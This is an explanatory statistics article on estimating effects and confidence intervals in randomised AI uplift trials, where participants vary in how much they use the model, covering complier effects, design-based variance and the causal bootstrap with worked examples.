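# Confidence intervals for AI uplift trials when participants' use of the model varies: what a causal bootstrap captures

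## What an uplift trial can estimate when people choose how much to use the model

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, called arms, and give only one of them access to the model. Both arms do the same task, and the researchers compare the results. Governments and AI companies use the findings to judge, among other things, how much a model could help someone do harm in biology or computer security.

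Random assignment determines who gets access to the model, but participants still choose how to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from three leading companies, and 76 to a control arm with the internet alone. Within the chatbot arm, total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to count text).

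An analyst with data like these usually has to report one estimate and a confidence interval around it, which is a range of values that shows how far chance could have pushed the estimate from the truth. The analyst first has to decide which effect the interval is for and which features of the trial could have turned out differently. The field's definitions leave the choice of effect open. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial), by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes an uplift study as measuring what "access to or use of" a model does to human performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), likewise uses the phrase "AI access or use". Access and use can have quite different effects when some people with access don't use the model.

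### Seen and unseen outcomes

The analyst has three records for each participant. Access, Z, is 1 if the person was randomly assigned access to the model and 0 if not. Use, D, is either whether the person used the model or how much they used it, measured in prompts or tokens, for example. The outcome, Y, is here 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Each participant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result the person would have with access to the model, and Y(0) is the result the same person would have without it. The effect of access on that person is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes can be observed. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, trace the idea of potential outcomes to Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s. The notation assumes that one person's result does not depend on who else received access, which would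 be false if participants shared tips with people in the other arm.

Here are six participants in an invented trial. A question mark stands for something that nobody observed.

| Participant | Access (Z) | Use (D) | Outcome (Y) | Y(1), with access | Y(0), without access | Would use the model if given it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | no |
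| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? | 1 | ? |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |

Two of the three people with access succeeded, compared with one of the three without, a difference of 33 percentage points. Recruiting more people would not fill the blanks, because each new participant would also have one. The last column also has gaps because participants 4, 5 and 6 did not have access to the model, so nobody knows which of them would have used it.

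### Three effects from one trial

The effect of access is the average of the individual differences over all N participants:

effect of access = (1/N) × Σ [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The effect of access includes the effect of whatever use follows from it. Medical statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. The simple difference between the arms estimates it without bias, because participants were assigned at random, regardless of skill or motivation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an effect of access of about 12 percentage points, since novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI models and over 17% with them. The main result of Hong and colleagues is also an effect of access. They found that 4 of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

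Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm. In the access arm, 60 people use the model and 40 never open it. Nobody in the control arm uses it. Using the model raises each user's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and having access without using it does nothing. The effect of use is then 20 points, but the effect of access, averaged over everyone who has it, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points.

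Those 20 points are the average effect on compliers, the participants who use the model if given access and do not use it otherwise. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this the local average treatment effect in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. In the vocabulary of EGAP's guide for people who run field experiments, *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, the 40 who ignore the model are "never-takers", and anyone who would use it in either arm is an "always-taker". Control arms rarely exclude all AI use. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasional use of AI tools.

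No one can pick out the compliers in a control arm, but the analyst can estimate their share. It is the uptake difference, meaning the share of users in the access arm minus the share in the control arm. Then:

effect of use among compliers = effect of access ÷ uptake difference = 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20 points

EGAP does the same calculation for a programme with 80% uptake and a difference of 40 between the arms, and gets 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The division is valid only if access to the model affects results solely through use and discourages nobody from using it.

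Comparing users with non-users in the access arm can give the wrong answer, because the two groups may differ in ability. Suppose the 60 users are the abler participants, who would succeed 30% of the time unaided and 50% with the model, while the never-takers succeed 10% of the time. Users then beat non-users by 40 points, twice the real effect. Or suppose people turn to the model because they are stuck. If users would succeed 10% of the time unaided and 30% with the model, and never-takers succeed 30% of the time on their own, the comparison gives zero. In both cases the two arms still differ by 12 points, and dividing by 0.60, the share who use the model, gives the real effect of 20 points. Athey and Imbens explain that randomisation justifies comparing people by the arm they were assigned to, but not by what they chose afterwards.

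Recording use as yes or no treats a person who sent one prompt the same as a person who sent a thousand. An analyst may instead want the effect of using the model more, such as sending 50 prompts rather than 10. Angrist and Imbens studied this case in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, with years of schooling as the amount. Under their assumptions, dividing the effect of access by the difference in average use between people with and without access gives a weighted average of the gains from each additional unit of use. A unit gets more weight if access causes more people to reach it.

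The average gain per prompt may not predict the benefit of sending more prompts. Suppose 30 of the 60 users send 10 prompts each and the other 30 send 50 each. The access arm then averages 18 prompts per person, and dividing the 12-point difference between the arms by 18 gives about 0.67 points per prompt. If the first ten prompts bring the whole gain of 20 points and the next forty add nothing, 0.67 is still a correct average, but using it to predict the benefit of going from 10 prompts to 50 would give 27 points when the true benefit is zero. A steady gain of 0.67 points per prompt would produce the same 12-point difference. To distinguish the two cases without relying on people's own choices, researchers would also have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by capping prompts at different levels.

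Hong and colleagues compared amounts of use within the chatbot arm. On a cell culture task, heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), which they took as evidence against a simple relation between dose and result. This evidence is weak because the interval is consistent with both a fair amount of harm and nearly triple the odds of success. Participants also chose how much to use the chatbots, so a real benefit could be masked if those who were struggling used them most.

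### Which effect matters for misuse risk

Someone who is deciding whether to release a model, and who expects the public to behave like the participants, needs the effect of access because it includes people who would never use the model. This effect depends heavily on uptake. If a better interface raised uptake from 60% to 90%, and the new users gained as much as the earlier ones, the effect of access would rise from 12 points to 18 with no change in the model. Athey and Imbens describe a similar problem in drug trials, where patients who know that a drug is unproven may stop taking it more readily than patients would after its approval.

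The effect of use among compliers is the more natural figure for someone who expects uptake to change. Athey and Imbens point out that no formal result supports the presumption that this effect carries over better to other settings. The presumption may fail here because the people who ignored the model could gain more or less from it than those who tried it. The effect of a larger amount of use helps answer different questions, such as whether to limit how much one account may ask, or how much worse the outcome might be if the user is persistent.

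None of the three is the effect on a determined and skilled misuser. Paskov and colleagues found in interviews with 16 practitioners that researchers cannot recruit such people, so they study students or professionals instead, whose motives and incentives are different. Dividing by uptake does not fix this, because it only changes the average from one over all the novices to one over the novices who opened the model, and they still prompt it like novices. One practitioner complained that studies mix up how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after a few years of getting better at it, when safety decisions often depend on the second.

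All three quantities are also averages. A gain of 12 points over a hundred people could mean slightly better odds of success for everyone, or certain success for twelve people who would otherwise have failed. The difference matters to a security official worried about one rare individual. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be an appropriate estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

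They were cautious partly because the models were changing quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the chatbots had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The estimate from the summer of 2025 therefore applies to the chatbots available then, as used by those novices. Its confidence interval reflects only chance variation within the trial, so it doesn't account for changes in the models or for the difference between a student volunteer and a capable attacker.

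### Three sources of chance

If the researchers ran the same trial again, the estimate would be different, partly because other people might sign up. Statisticians call this sampling uncertainty, and most textbook formulas are based on it. The draw might also give different participants access to the model, which creates assignment uncertainty, also called design uncertainty. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) describes both in terms of missing data, which are the people who never entered the sample in the first case and the question marks in the table above in the second. An economist with a record of every purchase in a grocery store has no sampling uncertainty about that store's shoppers, but still cannot see what the shoppers who received a discount would have bought without it.

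In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) distinguish claims about the people in a study, which random assignment supports, from claims about a larger population, which also require random sampling. Uplift trials seldom sample randomly. Most of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees recruited whoever was convenient, through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach, so the larger population they would represent is largely hypothetical.

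In the trial with 100 people in each arm, suppose that 22% of participants would succeed without access and 34% with it, and that access turns nobody's success into failure. Access then turns failure into success for 24 of the 200 people. Calculations made for this reference, using the variance formulas of Abadie and colleagues, show that redrawing the assignment among the same 200 people gives the estimate a standard deviation (its typical distance from its own average) of 5.9 points. Recruiting a fresh 200 from a large pool before each assignment raises it only to 6.3 points, so nearly all the variation in this example comes from the random assignment.

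The remaining source of chance is how much each participant uses the model. Someone who opened it after a bad morning might not have opened it in another week. One useless answer on the first day can put a person off for the rest of the study, and a lucky one can encourage them to keep using the model. The table has no separate column for use, because Y(1) is the result with access and whatever use follows. If participant 1 had not used the model, the entry under Y(1) might have been 0.

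The usual theory assumes by convention that a participant given access to the model again would reach the same result. *A Causal Bootstrap* (Imbens and Menzel, 2018) proposes a method that fills in each participant's unseen outcome and then redraws the assignment many times, treating both potential outcomes as fixed. Abadie and colleagues also treat them as fixed. This convention may suit a fertiliser trial better than a trial of a chatbot, which participants can use or ignore as they please.

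### Coverage

The coverage of a confidence interval is the share of repeated trials in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should contain it in 95 of every 100 trials, but the analyst cannot tell whether the interval from any single trial does. An interval is conservative if its coverage is higher than the stated level.

With only six participants, we can count every repeat. Suppose we could fill in the question marks in the table. Without access, participant 3 would have succeeded and participants 1 and 2 would have failed. With access, participants 4 and 5 would have used the model and succeeded, and participant 6 would have ignored it and failed. So four of the six succeed with access and two without, and the true effect of access is 33 points. The compliers are participants 1, 3, 4 and 5. Using the model changes the outcome for two of them, 1 and 5, so the effect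 of use among compliers is 50 points.

There are 20 ways to pick three people out of six for the access arm. In this example, the analyst's interval always extends 35 points on either side of the estimate. The table below, also calculated for this reference, covers all 20 draws.

| Estimate (points) | Number of draws | Interval | Contains the effect of access (33)? | Contains the effect of use (50)? |
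|---|---|---|---|---|
| −33 | 2 | −68 to 2 | no | no |
| 0 | 4 | −35 to 35 | yes | no |
| 33 | 8 | −2 to 68 | yes | yes |
| 67 | 4 | 32 to 102 | yes | yes |
| 100 | 2 | 65 to 135 | no | no |

The interval has coverage of 16 in 20, or 80%, for the effect of access. Coverage would be 12 in 20, or 60%, if the analyst presented the same numbers as an interval for the effect of use. The data and arithmetic are the same in both cases, so whether the interval is valid depends on which effect it is an interval for.

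Coverage also depends on what changes between repeats. In the 200-person example, an interval wide enough to have 95% coverage when only the assignment changes would contain the average effect in the larger pool about 93% of the time if each repeat also recruited new people. The shortfall is small because most participants gain nothing and the rest gain the same amount. It grows as the effect of access varies more between people, and disappears if the effect is the same for everyone. A complete statement of the result would therefore read something like "a 95% interval for the effect of access on these 200 participants, over repeated draws of who gets access". An analyst who wants to allow for people using the model differently next time has to add that to the description and find a method that accounts for it.

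## How much use varied in published trials, and how it was recorded

To account for differences in use, an analyst needs a record of who used the model and how much. The records from three published trials of novices on biology tasks differ greatly. The largest is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports a study in which people worked entirely on computers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the smallest, a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

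| Trial | Unit assigned to AI or no AI | People | Record of use | AI use in the control condition | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Person, at random | 153 | Chat logs, prompts, tokens, image uploads, screen time | 4 of 76 by their own report, 7 with no data | Newcombe for differences, Koopman for ratios |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Person, at random (47 people); successive tasks, by alternation (10 people) | 57 | Log of every model call on the study's platform, written reflections | Use outside the platform possible | 95% interval for an odds ratio |
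| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Person, at random | 10 | Observers' notes | No figure, but observers were present | Counts and percentages only |

An interval for assignment uncertainty has to come from redrawing access assignments the same way the researchers originally drew them. In the Active Site trial, the statistician drew assignments separately for morning and afternoon attendees, so each redraw should also handle the two groups separately.

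The assignment in the Scale AI study is harder to redraw. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, but the other ten participants alternated between the two conditions from task to task under a fixed rule, so there is no random assignment to repeat for them. Those ten also supplied most of the data. If everyone allotted to a task in the study's appendix completed it once, they gave about 390 answers and the randomly assigned group gave 60 (calculated for this reference).

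Researchers can also randomise tasks within people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in a trial of software developers that was not about misuse. It randomly chose which tasks each developer did with AI and which without. This removes differences in ability between developers from the comparison. The design suits short, separate jobs better than eight weeks of laboratory work, because a novice who learns a technique with a chatbot's help keeps the skill when working without it.

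### The laboratory trial

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. About four in five were undergraduates. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with no instruction from staff, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models, which covered how to write prompts and deal with false answers.

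The researchers supplied the laptops and phones. In the control arm, firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Participants in both arms could read online forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging apps. Participants in the access arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked other companies' models.

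People with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day. At that rate, someone who attended the average 37 sessions would have sent about 850 prompts. A bar chart in the paper shows the number of tokens for each of 75 people. The other two people in the access arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the chatbots. The text gives the lowest and highest totals but no median or quartiles, so an analyst would need the underlying data to work out what share of the tokens came from a few heavy users.

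The paper also reports that 40% of people with access never uploaded an image for a chatbot to analyse. This figure is probably too high, because it covers only the OpenAI and Google models. Anthropic's data did not include files, so anyone who uploaded images only to Claude would be counted as never having uploaded one. Anthropic's models accounted for about a quarter of all tokens.

Participants with chatbot access made fewer internet searches than the control arm, and both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial therefore compared people using a mixture of chatbots, searches and videos with people using searches and videos. A participant who barely used the chatbots may have spent the time watching demonstrations instead, which could have been the better choice for some of the manual work.

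Hong and colleagues also defined "engagement", which they combined with attendance to decide who had followed the protocol. A participant was engaged after one documented interaction with the tools provided. A single web search or attendance at a training event was enough. The rule had to work in both arms, and people in the control arm had no chatbot. It is almost useless as a measure of AI use, since a person with access could meet it without opening a chatbot.

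### AI use in the control arm

The laboratory's firewalls covered only the study's own devices during study hours. The researchers forbade participants to study the tasks at home and forbade the control arm to get help from AI, but they had no log of what people did on their own phones in the evening, so they relied on a survey when people finished or left the trial. In the control arm, 65 people said they had never used AI during the study, two said once, and two said occasionally, meaning in at most a quarter of sessions. The other seven did not answer.

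The missing answers noticeably affect the uptake difference. Suppose that anyone who used AI at all counts as a user, and that all 75 people in the token chart used it. If the four people who admitted using AI were the only users in the control arm, the uptake difference is 97% − 5% = 92 points. If all seven people without data also used it, the difference falls to 83 points. Dividing an effect by the uptake difference makes it 9% larger in the first case and 21% larger in the second (calculated for this reference). The true uptake difference could be lower still, because people have a reason not to admit breaking a rule.

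The Scale AI study's platform logged every call to its models, so the researchers could check whether control participants had used them there, but they could not see a chatbot open in another window. They argue that cheating was unlikely because most of the people doing written tasks were staff who worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. This weakens the financial motive to cheat, but people also use chatbots to save effort. The study also relied on participants to choose a search setting that hides Google's AI summaries, whereas Active Site blocked the summaries.

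At Los Alamos, observers watched participants throughout, which makes secret use less likely. But an expert offered help when people in either arm got stuck, and in the access arm this could include help writing another prompt. Some of the recorded success with the chatbot may therefore reflect an expert's skill at using it. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that the help also makes the control arm's success rate an unreliable guide to what people could do alone.

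### What the published intervals cover

Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method for the difference in success rates between the arms and Koopman's method for the ratio. Newcombe's method finds a range of plausible success rates for each arm and combines the two ranges. Both methods treat the people in each arm as independent draws from a large population, so they are designed for sampling uncertainty. Neither uses the records of prompts or tokens, because the intervals are for the effect of access.

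The Scale AI study's main result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the study's own overstated summary that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

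In the Los Alamos trial, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the whole task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the chatbot had made no difference to anyone, 26% of the possible random assignments would have favoured the access arm by at least this much (calculated for this reference). After a second attempt, the paper reports totals of four out of five with access and three out of five without. The control total does not match the paper's description, in which one control participant succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second.

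Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is so hard to measure. Their point about measurement is fair, but variation between people is a weaker objection because randomisation is meant to deal with it. This variation widens intervals but doesn't invalidate them, though with ten people a valid interval would be very wide. They also recommend recording success at each stage of a task and the prompts people use, which is useful whether or not one accepts their argument.

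### What prompts, tokens and self-reports miss

A count of prompts gives the same weight to a one-word reply and a page of laboratory notes, and it doesn't measure the quality of the prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the Active Site transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than models from 2026 did. Two people who sent 23 prompts a day could therefore have received very different help.

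Token counts reflect the length of a conversation, but some of that length may come from the model. Participants at Los Alamos complained that ChatGPT's long answers slowed them down, so a high count could indicate wasted time. Gemini Deep Research, which was available in the Scale AI study, produces a long report from a single request, so a person could use it heavily while sending few prompts. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a thousand tokens from one model may not be the same amount of text as a thousand from another. The caption of the Active Site chart describes tokens "generated by each participant", which leaves unclear whether the chatbots' replies count.

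These counts don't show whether people followed the advice. In one of the Active Site tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the access arm as having requested the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the requests with the participants' notebooks and found that many people had asked for several options at once. Only 29 went on to use, in their last attempt, a combination and a method that could have worked. Chat logs, like request forms, don't record what people do afterward.

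Self-reports can pick up use that no log records, such as a question typed into a phone at home, but they depend on memory and honesty, and people who leave a trial early may never fill in the survey. Researchers can also mistake a participant's silence for an answer. According to the summary of the Scale AI study, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The body of the paper describes these participants as having given no indication of difficulty, a group that would include anyone who didn't mention the subject.

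Researchers who keep several records of model use can check each against the others. Full transcripts are the most valuable because researchers can return to them with new questions, as they did more than a year after the Active Site trial ended. But transcripts take a long time to read, and researchers still need notebooks or observers to find out what participants did next.

### Who counts as a user

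To estimate the effect of use among compliers, an analyst has to use these records to classify each participant as a user or a non-user. The choice of threshold can change the estimate a great deal. In the invented trial from earlier, access raises success by 12 points and every user gains 20. Of the 100 people with access, 40 never open the model, 30 send 10 prompts each and 30 send 50 each. Everyone in both arms searches the web.

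| A user is anyone who | Users with access | Users in the control arm | Uptake difference (points) | Effect of access ÷ uptake difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made one web search or sent one prompt | 100 | 100 | 0 | undefined |
| sent at least 1 prompt | 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 points |
| sent at least 20 prompts | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 points |

The first definition resembles Active Site's rule for engagement. It makes everyone a user, so there is no uptake difference to divide by. The last definition gives 40 points, which is twice the real gain. The 30 people who sent 10 prompts also gained from the model, but they count as non-users under this definition, so their gains are attributed to the heavier users. This violates the condition that access affects results only through use, because access also helps people labelled as non-users.

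Counting everyone who sent at least one prompt as a user avoids this error, but the group may then include people who barely used the model. Suppose 10 of the 40 people who never opened the model had instead sent a single prompt out of curiosity and gained nothing. There would be 70 users, and the estimate would fall to 12 ÷ 0.70 = 17 points. This is a correct average for everyone who sent a prompt, but a poor guide to how much the model helps someone who uses it seriously.

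The Active Site data also require a choice about who counts as a user. If using one token is enough, up to 75 of the 77 people with access are users, and dividing by uptake hardly changes the estimate. If the threshold is the median use among those 75 people, only 38 are users, and the division roughly doubles the estimate (calculated for this reference, ignoring use in the control arm). Researchers should therefore fix the definition before they see the results. An analyst interested in heavy use would do better to treat the amount of use as a number than to raise the threshold, although the estimate is then an average gain per unit of use, which has its own limits.

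### Differences in skill

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners in July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was under way. Six of the studies they discussed were on biology, and the median study had 110 participants. The practitioners said that users differed in skill and that their skill kept changing. They also said that in some settings it was hard to keep the control arm from using AI, because so much everyday software now includes AI tools.

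The researchers then rated how specific each problem was to language models. They judged contamination between arms and differences in skill with AI to be familiar from other trials, but considered the usual remedies inadequate. They gave their highest rating to the problem of ensuring that participants receive the treatment the study specified, since a company can update a model or change its safety filters partway through a trial.

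Compliance is harder to define in an AI uplift trial than in a drug trial, where a patient who takes every pill has received the full dose. Two people can both use a chatbot every day, as the researchers intended, and still receive different treatments because they ask different questions.

Paskov and colleagues list training as one remedy. Active Site gave participants a four-hour course, but their token counts still ranged widely. A co-author of the trial explains in a post for METR that such a study measures the model's capability together with participants' ability to use it, which many people may be slow to develop. The trial cannot separate the two, so a small effect of access could come from a weak model or from novices who did not know what to ask.

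Knowledge of biology may also matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training could gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues tested for this pattern in the cell culture task and did not find it. Each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds ratio for access by 0.68 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.36). This is weak evidence against the idea because the interval is wide and nearly all the participants were beginners.

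Trials run by AI companies might fill some of these gaps, but outsiders often learn little about them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* mentions Anthropic's internal trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and reports that earlier uplift studies had around 8 to 10 people. Paskov and colleagues note that published accounts often leave out important details of method for safety reasons. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely to be published. Outsiders cannot recompute a confidence interval without the assignment procedure and the records of use.

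### The age of the evidence

All three trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results do not measure how much today's models can help a novice. The post for METR calls the Active Site result a "mid-2025 snapshot" and says companies released four new frontier models during the trial.

The figures for use are out of date too. Participants may need fewer prompts to get the same help from a current model if it handles vague questions better, or they may send more because they find it more useful. Someone planning a new trial can copy Active Site's methods of recording use, but should run a pilot before assuming 23 prompts a day or near-universal uptake.

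## Computing a causal bootstrap interval for the effect of access

To compute a causal bootstrap interval for the effect of access, an analyst needs only each participant's arm and outcome, and the procedure the researchers used to assign participants to arms. The analyst does not need a record of who used the model or how much.

### Treatment assigned and treatment received

In their abstract, Imbens and Menzel attribute the uncertainty in causal estimates, entirely or partly, to the "stochastic [random] nature of the treatment received". In their basic design, the treatment is a single yes-or-no variable that researchers assign at random, and everyone receives the treatment they are assigned. In an uplift trial, that treatment is access to the model rather than use of it. The only randomness the method allows for is in which people end up in which arm, so it does not cover chance differences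 in how much they prompt the model. The version published in 2021 also covers trials in which some people do not take their assigned treatment, but the target there is the effect of use among compliers.

Differences in use between people still count, because they are part of each person's outcome with access. Suppose one participant would send 1,000 prompts if given the model and would succeed, while another would never open it and would fail. Any redraw that puts the heavy user in the access arm includes the success that took 1,000 prompts. The average of Y(1) therefore reflects heavy users, light users and never-takers in the proportions in which they joined the trial. However, each person's use with access stays the same in every redraw.

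### The exact variance

Suppose a trial has N participants, and the researchers pick n1 of them by lot for the access arm and leave n0 in the control arm. Over all the ways the draw could have come out, the variance of the difference between the arms is exactly

variance = S0²/n0 + S1²/n1 − S01²/N

S0² is the variance of the outcomes that all N people would have without access, and S1² is the variance of the outcomes they would have with it. S01² is the variance of the individual effects, Y(1) − Y(0). The formula comes from Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work. For a yes-or-no outcome, S0² and S1² are each close to p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who would succeed in that condition.

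In the invented trial with 100 people in each arm, 22% would succeed without access and 34% with it, and access harms nobody. S0² is then 0.172, S1² is 0.226 and S01² is 0.106. The variance is 0.00172 + 0.00226 − 0.00053 = 0.00345. Its square root is 0.059, the standard deviation of 5.9 points given earlier.

The minus sign means that the estimate is more stable when access affects people more unevenly, which may seem odd. Moving one person from the control arm to the access arm shows why. If that person would succeed either way, the access arm gains a success and the control arm loses one, so the estimate rises by 2 points. If they would succeed in only one of the two conditions, it rises by 1 point, and if they would fail in both, it doesn't change. The draw therefore matters most when the people who would succeed with access are the same people who would succeed without it.

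Analysts can't estimate S01² from the data because they observe only one of each person's two outcomes. The arms show how many people succeed in each condition but not how many would succeed in both. The table shows three versions of the 200-person trial, calculated for this reference. In each, 44 people would succeed without access and 68 with it.

| Succeed either way | Succeed only with access | Succeed only without access | Fail either way | S01² | Standard deviation of the estimate (points) |
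|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 24 | 0 | 132 | 0.11 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 53 | 29 | 103 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 68 | 44 | 88 | 0.55 | 3.5 |

A chatbot that rescues 53 people and misleads 29 would on average produce the same success rates as one that rescues 24 and misleads nobody. Misleading some participants is quite possible, given how often the chatbots in the Active Site trial gave incorrect advice. A larger trial would measure the two success rates more precisely but would not show which row is correct.

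### Rank-matched pairing

Since S01² is unknown, the safe choice is to underestimate it, which overestimates the variance. The Neyman variance sets S01² to zero. Aronow, Green and Lee (2014) instead use the smallest value compatible with the outcomes in the two arms, which is above zero unless both arms have the same pattern of outcomes.

Rank-matched pairing produces that smallest value. The analyst sorts the outcomes in each arm and pairs them in order, starting with the lowest in each. Suppose the test scores are 20 and 60 without access, and 30 and 80 with access. Rank-matched pairing joins 20 to 30 and 60 to 80, so the individual effects are 10 and 20. Crossing the pairs joins 20 to 80 and 60 to 30, which gives effects of 60 and −30. The average effect is 15 either way, but the crossed effects are far more spread out.

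Imbens and Menzel prove the general result by repeating this swap. A series of such swaps can turn rank-matched pairing into any other pairing, and none of them makes the estimate more variable. They also show that every other pairing gives a strictly smaller variance. They caution that rank-matched pairing is the worst case for the average effect but not for every quantity. An interval for a feature of the distribution of individual effects, such as the median, needs a different pairing.

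With yes-or-no outcomes, rank-matched pairing amounts to assuming that access harms nobody, or helps nobody if the access arm did worse. The smallest possible S01² is then close to d − d², where d is the size of the difference between the two success rates. If the two rates are equal, the interval is as wide as one based on the Neyman variance. With arms of equal size, it is 7% narrower when the rates are 22% and 34%, and 20% narrower when they are 10% and 50%. The largest possible reduction with arms of equal size is 29%, which occurs when everyone in one of the arms has the same outcome (calculated for this reference).

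Even a slightly narrower interval can change whether a result excludes zero. Suppose 34 of 100 people succeed with access and 22 of 100 without. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, where a standard error is the estimate's standard deviation, itself estimated from the data. With the Neyman variance, this interval runs from −0.4 to 24.4 percentage points. With the variance of Aronow, Green and Lee, it runs from 0.5 to 23.5 points, which excludes zero. Each limit changes by less than one percentage point, so a careful analyst would call this result borderline whichever formula the protocol named.

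### From the data to the interval

Both of those intervals rely on the estimate following a bell curve, which may be a poor approximation in a small trial. The causal bootstrap replaces the bell curve with a simulation of the random assignment:

1. Take the outcomes in the control arm as an estimate of how outcomes without access are distributed, and those in the access arm as an estimate for outcomes with access.
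2. Build a population of size N by copying participants. If the participants are themselves the population of interest, N is the number of participants and this step is unnecessary.
3. Fill in each person's unseen outcome by rank-matched pairing.
4. Redraw the assignment at random. If N is larger than the trial, first draw a new set of participants from the population. Read off the outcome that each person would have in the newly assigned arm.
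5. Compute the new estimate and its standard error, using the variance of Aronow, Green and Lee. Subtract the original estimate from the new one and divide by the new standard error. Statisticians call this studentising.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the studentised values.

The 95% interval then has these limits:

lower limit = estimate − (97.5th percentile) × standard error

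upper limit = estimate − (2.5th percentile) × standard error

The upper percentile sets the lower limit because a redraw far above the original estimate shows how far an estimate can overshoot the true effect, and so how far below the estimate the true effect may be. If the estimate is 12 points, the standard error is 5.9 and the two percentiles are −2.0 and 2.1, the interval runs from −0.4 to 23.8 points, extending slightly further below the estimate than above it.

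The invented six-person trial is small enough for the analyst to fill in each participant's missing potential outcome by hand. The observed outcomes, sorted from low to high, are 0, 1, 1 in the access arm and 0, 0, 1 in the control arm. The analyst breaks ties at random; here participant 1 ranks below participant 3, and participant 6 ranks below participant 5. Filled-in values are in brackets.

| Participant | Access (Z) | Rank within arm | Y(1) | Y(0) |
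|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | lowest | 0 | [0] |
| 1 | 1 | middle | 1 | [0] |
| 3 | 1 | highest | 1 | [1] |
| 6 | 0 | lowest | [0] | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | middle | [1] | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | highest | [1] | 1 |

The completed table has the same values as the earlier coverage example, so its effect of access is 33 points, equal to the original estimate. In two of the 20 possible redraws, everyone in the access arm succeeds and everyone in the control arm fails. Neither arm then has any variation, so the standard error is zero and the studentised value is undefined. The method is therefore unsuitable for a pilot this small.

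Anyone programming these steps from the paper can run into three problems, one of which is ties. Imbens and Menzel's formula finds each outcome's percentile in its own arm and takes the outcome at the same percentile in the other arm. Applied literally to tied outcomes, it puts every success at the top percentile. In the six-person trial, the completed table would then show success rates of 50% without access and 83% with it, when the arms had 33% and 67% (calculated for this reference). Ranking individuals and breaking ties at random, as above, avoids this error. The error matters a great deal in uplift trials, where nearly every outcome is tied with many others.

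The redraw can also introduce error. The 2018 draft reassigns each person by an independent coin flip but still divides by the original arm sizes. In the 200-person example, this would raise the standard deviation of the redrawn estimates from 5.9 to 7.1 points (calculated for this reference), because the number of people in each arm would also vary. In the version accepted for publication, Imbens and Menzel pick exactly n1 people in each redraw, which matches a trial that fixed its arm sizes in advance.

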